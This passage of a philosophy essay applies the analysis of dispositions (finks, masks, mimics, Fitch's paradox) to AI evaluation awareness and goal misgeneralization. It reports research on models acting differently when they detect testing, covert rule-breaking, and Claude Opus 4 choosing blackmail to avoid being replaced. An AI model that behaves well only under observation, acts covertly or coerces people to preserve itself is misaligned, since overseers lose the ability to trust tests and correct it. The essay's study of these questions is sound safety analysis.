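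If Alice had pressed the other button, she would have seen either +1 or −1, just as the melted coin would have landed either heads or tails. The slogan is compatible with this, because Peres denies only that there is a fact about which result she would have seen. The experiments alone do not establish his conclusion, as Bohm's theory shows. It also depends on his unwillingness to accept that a choice in one place can affect a result in another.

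In 1878 Peirce thought that we could describe what would have happened in whatever way was most convenient without getting any fact wrong. That is not true of these particles. Nobody can observe what result Alice would have got from the button she did not press. But the claim that there was always such a result, together with the other two assumptions, implies a limit on the results that people do observe. The claim is therefore connected with observation through other assumptions, as Ayer and Quine described, and the observations count against all three assumptions taken together.

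This does not undermine Peirce's later claim about the diamond. Hardness requires only that the diamond would almost certainly have resisted being scratched, not that each of its particles have a result for every measurement someone might have made on it. Quantum mechanics itself helps explain that resistance through the bonds between the carbon atoms.

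## What can be verified when the test changes the thing tested?

Hitting a glass to find out whether it is fragile relies on the simple conditional analysis, according to which a thing has a disposition exactly when it would give the response if the stimulus came. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample in which the stimulus itself adds or removes the disposition. Everyone can see the result of such a test, but it gives the wrong answer about whether the thing had the disposition beforehand.

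### Finks, masks and mimics

In Martin's example, an electrical wire is live if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. A dead wire is connected to an "electro-fink", a machine that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. An electrician who tests the wire will see current flow and conclude that it was live all along, though it was dead until the test. The machine can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead whenever a conductor touches it. The electrician then sees no current and wrongly concludes that the wire was dead before the test.

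A *fink* is something that adds or removes a disposition at the moment the disposition's stimulus condition occurs. David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fink which removes a disposition can be as ordinary as a fast circuit-breaker.

Lewis also answers an objection about timing. If the wire stays live for a moment after the conductor touches it, current should flow in that moment, making the conditional true. If the wire goes dead instantly, the example requires a kind of causation that we never encounter. Lewis replies that many dispositions take time to produce their effects. Electrocuting someone takes a certain current for a certain time, and a circuit-breaker can stop the process partway. So the wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, even though nobody who touched it would be electrocuted.

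A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its manifestation. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate the difference with a fireplace fire that is disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot. If a heat detector turns on a sprinkler, the fire dies down and loses the disposition, so the sprinkler is a fink. If the detector instead drops steel plates around the fireplace, the fire burns just as fiercely but can't spread, so the plates are a mask. A neighbour who sees only that the house is still standing can't tell whether the sprinkler or the plates stopped the fire from spreading.

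Finally, a *mimic* produces the response in a thing that lacks the disposition. Handfield and Bird's example is an iron pot attached to a grenade that goes off at the slightest knock. The pot would break if someone struck it, but iron pots aren't fragile.

| Case | Does it have the disposition before the test? | Does it give the response in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| live wire with a circuit-breaker (fink) | yes | no |
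| dead wire with an electro-fink (fink) | no | yes |
| fragile glass in thick packing (mask) | yes | no |
| iron pot with a grenade (mimic) | no | yes |

### Lewis's repair

Lewis kept the conditional but changed what it supposes. With a few simplifications, his version is:

> x is disposed to do M when S occurs if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if S occurred and x kept B for long enough, S and x's having B would together cause x to do M.

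An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. B might be the live wire's supply of free electrons. If a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept B, current would flow. The wire therefore counts as live, even though the circuit-breaker would intervene. The dead wire has no such property until the machine supplies it.

Lewis requires B to be intrinsic so that a thing isn't credited with a disposition that belongs to something else. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very large brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible for this belongs to the brother. Lewis also requires B to help cause the response, because otherwise B could be any property, such as the colour of the glass. In his full version, B must include everything inside the thing that contributes to the response. Otherwise a glass that had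 only half of what makes a glass fragile, but would gain the other half when struck, would already count as fragile.

If the glass were struck and its whole intrinsic character stayed the same, it could not bend, compress or vibrate. It would therefore never break and, as Lewis remarks, would only astonish a knowledgeable observer.

With this repair, the right test is for the electrician to disconnect the machine before touching the wire. This is easy if he knows about the machine, but if he doesn't, he will still get the wrong answer. Lewis's formula states what makes it true that the wire is live, but the phrase "some intrinsic property B" doesn't identify the property to protect during the test. In some cases nobody could protect that property, so nobody could make the observation that would settle the matter, though we can suppose it made.

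### What the repair leaves unsolved

Lewis's formula does not obviously help with masks. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure when someone strikes it, and still does not break. The formula does not help with mimics either. Lewis's own example is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. If the Hater of Styrofoam is within earshot, he comes and tears the dish apart. The dish keeps the structure that makes the sound, and that structure is one of the causes of the breaking, so by the formula the dish is disposed to break when struck.

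Lewis thought that these cases raise no new problem about dispositions and only show that we have described the stimulus or the manifestation carelessly. We can correct the stimulus by saying that the glass is disposed to break if struck *without packing*, or correct the manifestation by saying that fragile things break by a certain direct process, which does not involve a man with a grudge. Lewis added that whether to speak of masks at all may be a matter of "styles of book-keeping".

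The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension in Lewis's position. Lewis argued that a glass a sorcerer stands ready to protect is still fragile, because it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses that are fragile. But the packed glass is also an exact duplicate of unpacked ones. If they are disposed to break when struck, it should be too, so Lewis can't avoid the problem by denying that it is. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Gundersen weighs several ways of defending Lewis against masks and mimics in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (2017), and Markus Schlosser proposes another change to the formula in *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018).

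Mellor adds the phrase "in circumstances of a kind C", where C excludes anything the stimulus causes that would block the response, such as a floor that softens when a glass lands on it. He doesn't think anyone needs to list these circumstances, as long as they are common enough for us to rely on in practice. Critics worry that adding such a phrase reduces the claim to saying that the glass would break unless it didn't.

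David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do M in S if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of S. On this view, a glass protected by a sorcerer is fragile because it would break in most situations where something strikes it, including all those without the sorcerer. It is hard to say what proportion is suitable, or how to compare proportions when there are infinitely many cases. Still, people deal with interference in a similar way in practice, by testing a thing in many different circumstances and hoping that no fink or mask is present in all of them. Varying the circumstances does not help if the interference is present whenever the thing is tested.

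### When the interference comes from inside

The sorcerer, the packing and the steel plates are all outside the thing under test. Handfield and Bird argue that a fink or mask inside it leaves no disposition to interfere with. Their example is a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile if radiation gets too high. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down. So are the uranium and the raised rods together, although the fail-safe would intervene. But the whole assembly, including the fail-safe, is not disposed to melt down, provided that the fail-safe works.

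They make the same point with lactose intolerance. Joon is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to his drinks, which masks his intolerance. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, but nobody says that he is lactose intolerant and that his body masks it.

Other philosophers, including Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara, think that a thing can have a disposition along with an internal fink or mask. They have a reasonable case. If engineers unbolt the fail-safe and change nothing else, what remains is disposed to melt down, and it seems odd that removing a part would give the remainder a power that nothing in it had before. Handfield and Bird can reply that the uranium, but not the assembly, had the power all along. This seems right, and it makes the dispute less important than it looks, since both sides agree about what would happen with and without the fail-safe. It matters more to say which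 object is meant and whether anybody is likely to unbolt the part.

### A truth that nobody could verify

The electrician could get the right answer by disconnecting the machine. But some truths cannot be verified by any method, because verifying them would make them false.

Suppose that somebody melts down a jar of coins before anyone has counted them, and nobody ever finds out how many there were. Then one of these two sentences is true:

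- The number of coins was even, and nobody ever verifies that it was even.
- The number of coins was odd, and nobody ever verifies that it was odd.

Yet nobody could have verified either of them. The logician Frederic Fitch published the general result in 1963, as Theorem 5 of a paper on the logic of concepts such as knowledge. He stated it for knowledge, but it also holds for verification, assuming that whoever verifies "A and B" verifies both A and B, and that whatever somebody verifies is true. Let p be any sentence.

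1. Suppose that somebody verifies "p, and nobody ever verifies p".
2. Then she verifies the part before the comma, so somebody verifies p.
3. What she verifies is true, so the part after the comma is true, and nobody ever verifies p.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so nobody can verify the whole sentence.

The sentence may well still be true. So if *every* truth could be verified, no sentence of this form would be true, and every truth would be verified by someone at some time. That is absurd, because some jars melt without anyone ever counting what is in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*, philosophers who rediscovered the proof in the 1970s took it to refute verificationism.

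It refutes versions such as Schlick's, which require that verifying a sentence be logically possible. Schlick would have accepted each half of the sentence about the coins as meaningful, and joining two meaningful sentences with "and" does not produce nonsense. The weaker view that some possible observation must *bear* on the sentence survives, because observation can still count against it, though not for it. Anyone who counts the coins refutes both sentences, whatever the number turns out to be, because the count verifies whether it was even or odd.

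(An anti-realist of Dummett's kind has another way out. If he doesn't assume that the number was either even or odd, he need not accept that one of the two sentences is true. For a jar of coins, this is a high price to pay.)

### Three meanings of "only when unobserved"

Suppose someone says that a cashier steals from the till only when unobserved. Any particular theft that nobody ever detects is a truth of Fitch's kind, but the general claim about the cashier is not. Whether anyone can test that claim depends on what "unobserved" means.

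The claim may mean that he steals only when he is in fact unobserved, whatever he thinks. A hidden camera would never catch him, even if he had no idea it was there. Nobody could watch him steal, but his employer could count the money at night. If she switches the hidden camera on and off at random, and money goes missing only on days when it is off, she has evidence for the claim. That would be astonishing, because his conduct would depend on a camera he could not detect. If counting the money also counts as observing him, the claim is like the one about the glass that turns blue whenever nothing registers its colour, and we have the same kind of reason to think it false.

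More likely, the speaker means that the cashier steals only when he *believes* nobody is watching. This is easy to test. A hidden camera leaves that belief in place and records what he does. A dummy camera that he thinks is real provides a second test, since he should not steal in front of it even though nobody is watching.

Or the speaker may mean that the cashier steals only when he *could not* be observed. A hidden camera will find nothing, because he can be observed wherever there can be a camera. Counting the money will also find nothing if a count would reveal a theft, because the count is then another way of observing him.

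| He steals only when he ... | A hidden camera records ... | With a dummy camera that he takes to be real, and nobody watching, he ... |
|---|---|---|
| is in fact unobserved | no theft | steals |
| believes himself unobserved | theft | does not steal |
| could not be observed | no theft | does not steal, if someone could look |

The claim in the bottom row can't be tested directly. Its stimulus condition is met only when no one can observe the man, so whenever we do observe him, he will be indistinguishable from an honest man. We can describe the thefts even though we can't describe a way to catch one. Indirect evidence is still possible in principle, for example from a well-tested theory of what makes people steal, but the claim depends on such a theory much more than the claim about the unstruck glass does.

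A real cashier responds to signs that nobody could observe him, such as a locked door or a broken camera, rather than to the fact itself, and signs can mislead. If he steals when he *concludes* that nobody could observe him, the claim is about what he believes, and his employer can test it by misleading him. The claim would be untestable only if he were never wrong about whether he could be observed.

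*Believes*, as applied to a learned system here, need only mean that something in the system's computation varies with signs of observation and affects its behavior. It doesn't require consciousness.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes two worries about AI that correspond to different rows of the table. He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use. If developers train an AI system to deceive less and then catch it deceiving less often, it may have become honest, or it may have got better at judging when they would catch it. The second explanation is a claim about what the system believes, and randomised audits that the system cannot anticipate would help to test it.

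Karnofsky names the other worry after King Lear, who found out what his daughters were like only after he had given them his kingdom. An AI system might behave well as long as people can correct it and badly once they no longer can. People could observe the bad behaviour, but too late to correct the system. Karnofsky says there is no clean way to test for this. Developers could stage a false opportunity to take control, just as the employer could mislead her cashier, but how much they learn depends on whether the system mistakes it for a real one.

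### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In *evaluation awareness*, a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem about which hypotheses are *identifiable*. A hypothesis is identifiable if no rival hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The testers observe the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
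- The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the model's behaviour depends on signs of testing.
- Two of these hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation the testers observe, and different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no behavioural test confined to those situations can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of any exchange between testers and model depends on how likely the testers are to ask each question, how likely each sign of testing is to be present, and how likely the model is to give each answer. All three are the same under both hypotheses throughout the test. Every possible set of test results therefore has the same probability under both, and no rule for using the results to choose between them can do better than guessing.

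Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid with lava tiles. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge. In real use, the guardrails are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another steers by the guardrails and walks into the lava when they are missing. A third also aims to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. All three can pass the 1,000 tests.

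The clumsy agent and the one that takes short cuts are both evaluation-aware by Santos-Grueiro's definition, which requires only that behaviour depend on something correlated with testing. Reading "aware" in its ordinary sense would therefore be misleading. The obvious remedy in this example is for the testers to remove some guardrails. The theorem then applies to any remaining differences between testing and real use.

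### How far tested and real behaviour can differ

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how different a model's behaviour can be in testing and in real use:

> V ≤ √(2I)

V is the gap, the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any kind of response. I is the information, measured in *nats*, that the model's input carries about whether the model is being tested or in real use. Learning how a fair coin landed gives about 0.69 nats, which is the most that anything can reveal about a question with two equally likely answers.

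Whether the model is being tested can affect its response only through its input, so the response cannot carry more information about this than the input does. If testing and real use are equally likely, the information in the response equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference, between the model's two patterns of behaviour. That divergence is always at least V²/2, so V²/2 is at most I, which gives the formula.

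If I is 0.02 nats, V can be up to √0.04, or 0.20. A model that gives a certain bad response in 1 per cent of tests might then give it in as many as 21 per cent of real cases.

0.02 nats is very little information, almost exactly what a cue carries if it correctly indicates "test" or "real use" 60 per cent of the time. A model that has only this cue and misbehaves whenever the cue indicates real use will misbehave in 60 per cent of real cases and 40 per cent of tests, a gap of 0.20. So the formula gives nearly the best possible limit for weak cues.

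| How often the cue is right | Information in nats | Largest gap the formula allows | Gap if the model simply follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Once I reaches 0.5 nats, the formula allows a gap of 1 and so rules nothing out. In a long task, a model may come across enough small clues to reach that level. For example, twenty-five independent clues of 0.02 nats each could add up to 0.5.

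In the example, the model that follows a weak cue misbehaves in 40 per cent of tests, so the testers will soon notice. A model that never misbehaves in tests can do so only in response to inputs that never occur in tests. If its input carries no more than 0.02 nats of information about whether it is being tested, the same reasoning limits the bad response to about 6 per cent of real cases, rather than 20, though that may still be far too many. The general formula guarantees a gap below one in ten thousand only if the testers reduce I to five billionths of a nat.

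They would also have to know what I is, which is difficult. If they build a detector to tell tests from real use and it fails, the model may still find a difference that the detector missed. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why realistic tests are worth the trouble than for guaranteeing anything about a particular model.

### Does the theorem assume what it needs?

The theorem's third assumption is that there are two hypotheses that agree in every test and disagree elsewhere. Once this is assumed, little is left to prove. The proof doesn't use the assumption about signs of testing, so it would work equally well for a glass, if the rival hypotheses were that glasses always break when they fall and that they break only when they fall before next Tuesday. This is Goodman's problem again, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the result is conditional and that such rivals exist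 simply because testing is finite.

The theorem also doesn't establish how probable the rivals are. Suppose that before any tests we think a model is 90 per cent likely to behave well everywhere, 9 per cent likely to behave badly everywhere, and 1 per cent likely to behave badly only outside tests. Suppose also that a model that behaves badly everywhere would certainly fail the tests. If the model passes, we should raise the probability that it behaves well everywhere to 90/91, or about 98.9 per cent. The odds between this hypothesis and the one that it behaves badly only outside tests are still 90 to 1, as the theorem requires. But the tests have reduced the probability that it behaves badly at all from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

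The conclusion therefore depends on the 1 per cent, which must come from somewhere other than the test results. For the photon that vanishes once it is out of reach, the corresponding number is tiny, because nothing in physics suggests such a rule. We can't assume it is that small for AI models, because training rewards a model for how it behaves in the situations that training includes, and those often resemble tests more than real use. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing less directly. This took only ordinary training methods, so such models are easy to make on purpose, but the experiment doesn't show how often they arise unintentionally.

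### Fink, mask or neither?

An ordinary test doesn't change a model's parameters. If those parameters are the categorical basis of a disposition to misbehave, that basis remains throughout the test, so evaluation awareness is not a fink in the way a circuit-breaker is. If developers use the test results for further training, that is more like a fink, because the parameters then change as a result of what the test revealed. But they change only after the model has responded, so the change doesn't hide the response.

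Whether evaluation awareness is a mask depends on how we describe the disposition. If a model is disposed to deceive its users whenever this would help it finish a task, then signs of testing mask the disposition. If it is disposed to deceive them whenever this would help *and nothing suggests a test*, then a recognisable test never meets the stimulus condition, just as putting sugar in oil doesn't test whether it dissolves in water. Lewis would call this a choice between styles of book-keeping, but the second description is more useful, because testers can see from it what to change. It also avoids the question of whether something inside the model can mask its dispositions. Handfield and Bird would deny that a model which reliably restrains itself in tests is disposed to deceive regardless of the circumstances, and they might be right, but the model could still deceive its users when nothing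 suggests a test.

An external filter that blocks a model's harmful answers before they reach the user is a straightforward mask, because the model still has the disposition to give such answers even though the model and filter together do not.

### What researchers have measured

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. These figures measure only whether a model can recognise a test, and a model that recognises one but behaves as it would have anyway resembles neither a fink nor a mask.

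Models also mention testing more often than they used to. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, mentions of a possible test in a model's written reasoning rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent of cases during training. These figures count only what the model wrote, so they do not show how often signs of testing affected its behaviour.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they judge that they are being tested. In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which models working for a fictional company could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it stated that it was in a test. But the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, so something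 else in its reasoning might have led it both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail.

To find out whether a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief and leave everything else alone. OpenAI and Apollo Research attempted this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They had trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often mentioned testing, so the researchers altered those parts of the reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning indicated a test and more when it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on the models believing they are being tested. This fits a disposition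 to act covertly under conditions that include the absence of signs of testing, although a model whose reasoning has been altered is not in quite the same state as one that reached the same view unaided.

The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. Researchers then suppressed the patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of a test. In some cases the model behaved worse, but generally no worse than earlier models had without any such intervention. So recognising tests accounted for some of its good behaviour, but apparently not most of it. This conclusion assumes that the researchers suppressed the right patterns and disturbed nothing else.

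Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) checked a method of this kind on a model whose disposition they already knew. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, they trained the model to add a harmless kind of annotation to its computer code in tests but not in real use. When they suppressed its internal representation of being tested, it wrote code as it did in real use, even when there was an obvious sign of testing. Suppressing that representation is the nearest equivalent to disconnecting the electro-fink and touching the wire again. A disposition that arose without deliberate training might be harder to expose.

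Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a contrived scenario for a story may play the villain because the story seems to call for one. That is a mimic, since the bad behaviour appears without the disposition the testers were looking for. This was probably not the main effect in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, where the model blackmailed less often when it said it was in a test. Still, a bad result in an artificial scenario may not predict what the model would do in real use.

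Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research had examined an early version of the model and found no serious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Everyone involved understood the claim that the model would behave differently if it saw no signs of a test, but evidence for or against it was hard to get.

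## Do two goals differ if they have produced the same behaviour so far?

Like the claim about the glass, the claim that a model would misbehave if it saw no signs of a test links one kind of situation to one kind of response. People who worry about AI often claim something broader, that a model has a *goal* its developers did not intend. A goal leads to many different responses in many situations, most of which never arise. Two different goals can therefore lead to the same behaviour in every situation a system has faced so far.

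### What a goal adds to a single response

A glass shows its fragility by breaking, but no single movement shows that a falcon is hunting, because what the falcon does depends on where its prey is. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) describes a mid-twentieth-century theory of what falcons and heat-seeking missiles have in common, stated without mentioning wants or intentions. On this theory, a system is directed at an outcome if its behaviour is *plastic* and *persistent*. Plastic behaviour reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Persistent behaviour corrects for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome, as when the prey moves and the falcon turns.

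The theory has difficulty explaining goals that are not achieved. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching fits the goals of catching a mouse and catching a bird equally well. The natural remedy is to add what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, but Tugby shows that this leads to the same counterexamples as the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. If the cat's owner would have brought out salmon at that moment, the cat would have lost interest in the mouse, so the salmon is a fink. A bird of prey that always wounds its victims but never manages to kill them behaves as if it aimed only to wound, which is a case of mimicry. Critics of the theory had published such examples at least a decade before Martin's electro-fink.

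Scheffler also pointed out that the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it is not crouching there for cream. One conditional is therefore not enough to identify a goal, but more of them help. If someone blocked the mousehole, a cat that was waiting for a mouse would probably leave, while a cat that was only resting would stay. The claim that the cat is after a mouse covers this whole pattern of conditionals, so evidence for any one of them is compatible with other goals.

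### If actions had different effects

The conditionals that matter most may be those about what a system would do if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour in such cases. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

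In one worked example, a mouse is on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

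Suppose the cheese is usually on the left instead, or the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. Either change reverses the two figures. Once it learns of the change, a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left, while a mouse that only has a habit of turning right will not, even though the two mice behaved identically until then.

The condition that the mouse has learned of the change matters. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most programs trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and has its parameters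 adjusted to make rewarding actions more likely. Once training stops, the parameters no longer change, so the program generally can't adapt. Retraining it under new conditions would test the training process and alter the program.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt used changes of this kind for another purpose in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They showed that an agent which chooses well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned what causes what in its environment. Their method mixes two versions of the environment in different proportions and finds the mixture at which the agent switches choices. But as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, the method takes the agent's goal as given.

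The mouse illustrates this limitation. If it likes the cheese equally on both sides, it should switch to the left when the chance of cheese on the right drops below one half. If it instead switches at two thirds, it may like cheese on the left twice as much, or it may underestimate how often the cheese is on the right. Someone who knew either its goal or its beliefs could work out the other, but its choices alone fit both explanations.

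### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on goals that produce the same behaviour in some situations but not in others uses CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs to play it on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The programs earned 10 points for reaching the coin and could earn points in no other way. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

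The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The character still handled enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, because the program's abilities carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was the wrong one.

The success rate alone would not have shown this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels. A program that switched at random among three rightward moves still got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in its path. The difference may reflect only the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

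Small changes in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for programs to learn to find coins anywhere.

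Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the original program was heading right or heading for the wall, by making the wall permeable. The character reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going through it every time. The program has two parts, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how many points are still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it, and they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the actor's behaviour fits "go right", the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither fits "get the coin".

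### Before anyone moved the coin

On the day training finished, two of the researchers could have disagreed about the program's goal, one saying "it wants the coin" and the other "it wants to go right". Every level the program had played in training fits both claims.

The researchers were still making different claims, because they made different predictions about a level with the coin in the middle. They could build such a level and test the predictions, so even a strict verificationist would count the claims as meaningful. The program's fixed parameters determined how likely it was to make each move on any given screen, so it was true before anyone moved the coin that the character would usually run past one in the middle of a level. The researchers had no behavioural evidence for this that day, because nothing the program had done in training favoured either claim.

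On this reading, "it wants the coin" was false. It is less clear that "it wants to go right" was true, because that claim covers many cases besides the one tested. Suppose someone reversed a level so that the character started on the right and the coin was on the left. If the program's goal is to go right, it should press against the right-hand wall. If its goal is to get away from its starting point, it should run left. But it might do neither, and move about aimlessly until an enemy killed it. In that case no goal describes its behaviour on reversed levels, and there may be no answer to which goal it has there.

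Langosco and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition, which compares how probable a path is if the program is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the program is a mere *device*, which makes a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. They tried the definition on artificial paths through a grid of squares. When the path went efficiently to the target's old position after the target had moved, the probability that it came from something pursuing a goal was 0.9999. When the path wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the probability was about 0.07. A claim about a goal is therefore clearer if it specifies a range of circumstances, as in "on levels like these, it heads right".

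### Two reward functions with the same best moves

The ambiguity is easy to reproduce on paper. Take a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching the target earns 10 points and ends the game. One reward function makes the coin the target, and the other makes square 5 the target. In training, the coin is always on square 5. The table gives the most points a player can get after a first step to the left or to the right. (On square 1, a step to the left hits the wall and wastes a point.)

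| Coin on | Player on | Target is the coin: left, right | Target is square 5: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| square 5 | square 1 | 5, **6** | 5, **6** |
| square 5 | square 2 | 5, **7** | 5, **7** |
| square 5 | square 3 | 6, **8** | 6, **8** |
| square 5 | square 4 | 7, **9** | 7, **9** |
| square 2 | square 3 | **9**, 7 | 6, **8** |

The two reward functions give the same numbers in the four training situations, so the same moves score best under both. In the bottom row, which never occurs in training, opposite moves score best. No amount of further training on the first four rows could favour one function over the other, so the goal the program ends up with depends on which pattern its training method learns more easily.

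*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*, and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal. It is concerned with more serious tasks than collecting coins. For example, people might train a model to say whether computer code is sound. A model that reports the truth and one that reports what a human evaluator would conclude will give the same answers until the code contains a fault too subtle for the evaluator to notice.

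Adding a few revealing cases does not always help. Suppose that one training game in a hundred starts from the bottom row, and that only the coin earns points. A program that always runs right will miss the coin in that game and lose about 10 points. That averages only 0.1 points per game, compared with a typical score of about 7.5, so training might stop before correcting the loss. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a program pursuing the wrong goal can pass if the revealing cases are rarer than the margin of error that training tolerates.

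They then measured what proportion of training levels must distinguish the two goals for the intended one to be learned, using three maze games in which a mouse should find cheese or open chests. In one game the cheese was nearly always in the top left-hand corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in the game with chests, but only about 1 per cent in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Together with the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun, these figures suggest that there is no standard safe proportion.

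Their remedy is a second program that chooses the training levels, looking for those where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that heads for the corner falls far short whenever the cheese is elsewhere. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels were revealing. An ideal version would provably never leave the mouse with the wrong goal on any level the second program could choose, but the real versions sometimes did. The method also needs a reward that is correct on the revealing levels, and a way to find or construct those levels.

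### Predicting which goal a program will learn

If training leaves two goals open, can anyone predict which one the program will acquire? In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 programs to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black diamond, in small mazes. Most of the programs learned to pursue one object and then, in a second stage, another. The researchers then had each program choose between the objects in 276 pairs, 100 times per pair. Some of the objects had colours and shapes the program had never encountered.

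Training didn't require the programs to choose consistently between such objects, but they largely did. The researchers used some of the pairs to give every object a score for each program, and the scores correctly predicted which object the program would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage also tended to persist after the second. For example, if both objects had the same shape, the program came to value that shape more and learned less about the new object's colour than it otherwise would have.

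Brown and Young could predict much of this from a program's training history alone. Their model describes each program with ten numbers, while the network itself has 4.8 million parameters. When they fitted the model only to programs trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of programs trained in two. A claim about an unseen choice needs a linking assumption like this one, which the researchers could test on other programs first.

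This finding is not yet a general law. They used one type of network in one type of maze, and trained only one program for each training history. Shape generally mattered more than colour in their mazes, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a program trained to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Anyone who had generalised from one experiment would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

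### Behaviour does not fix reward

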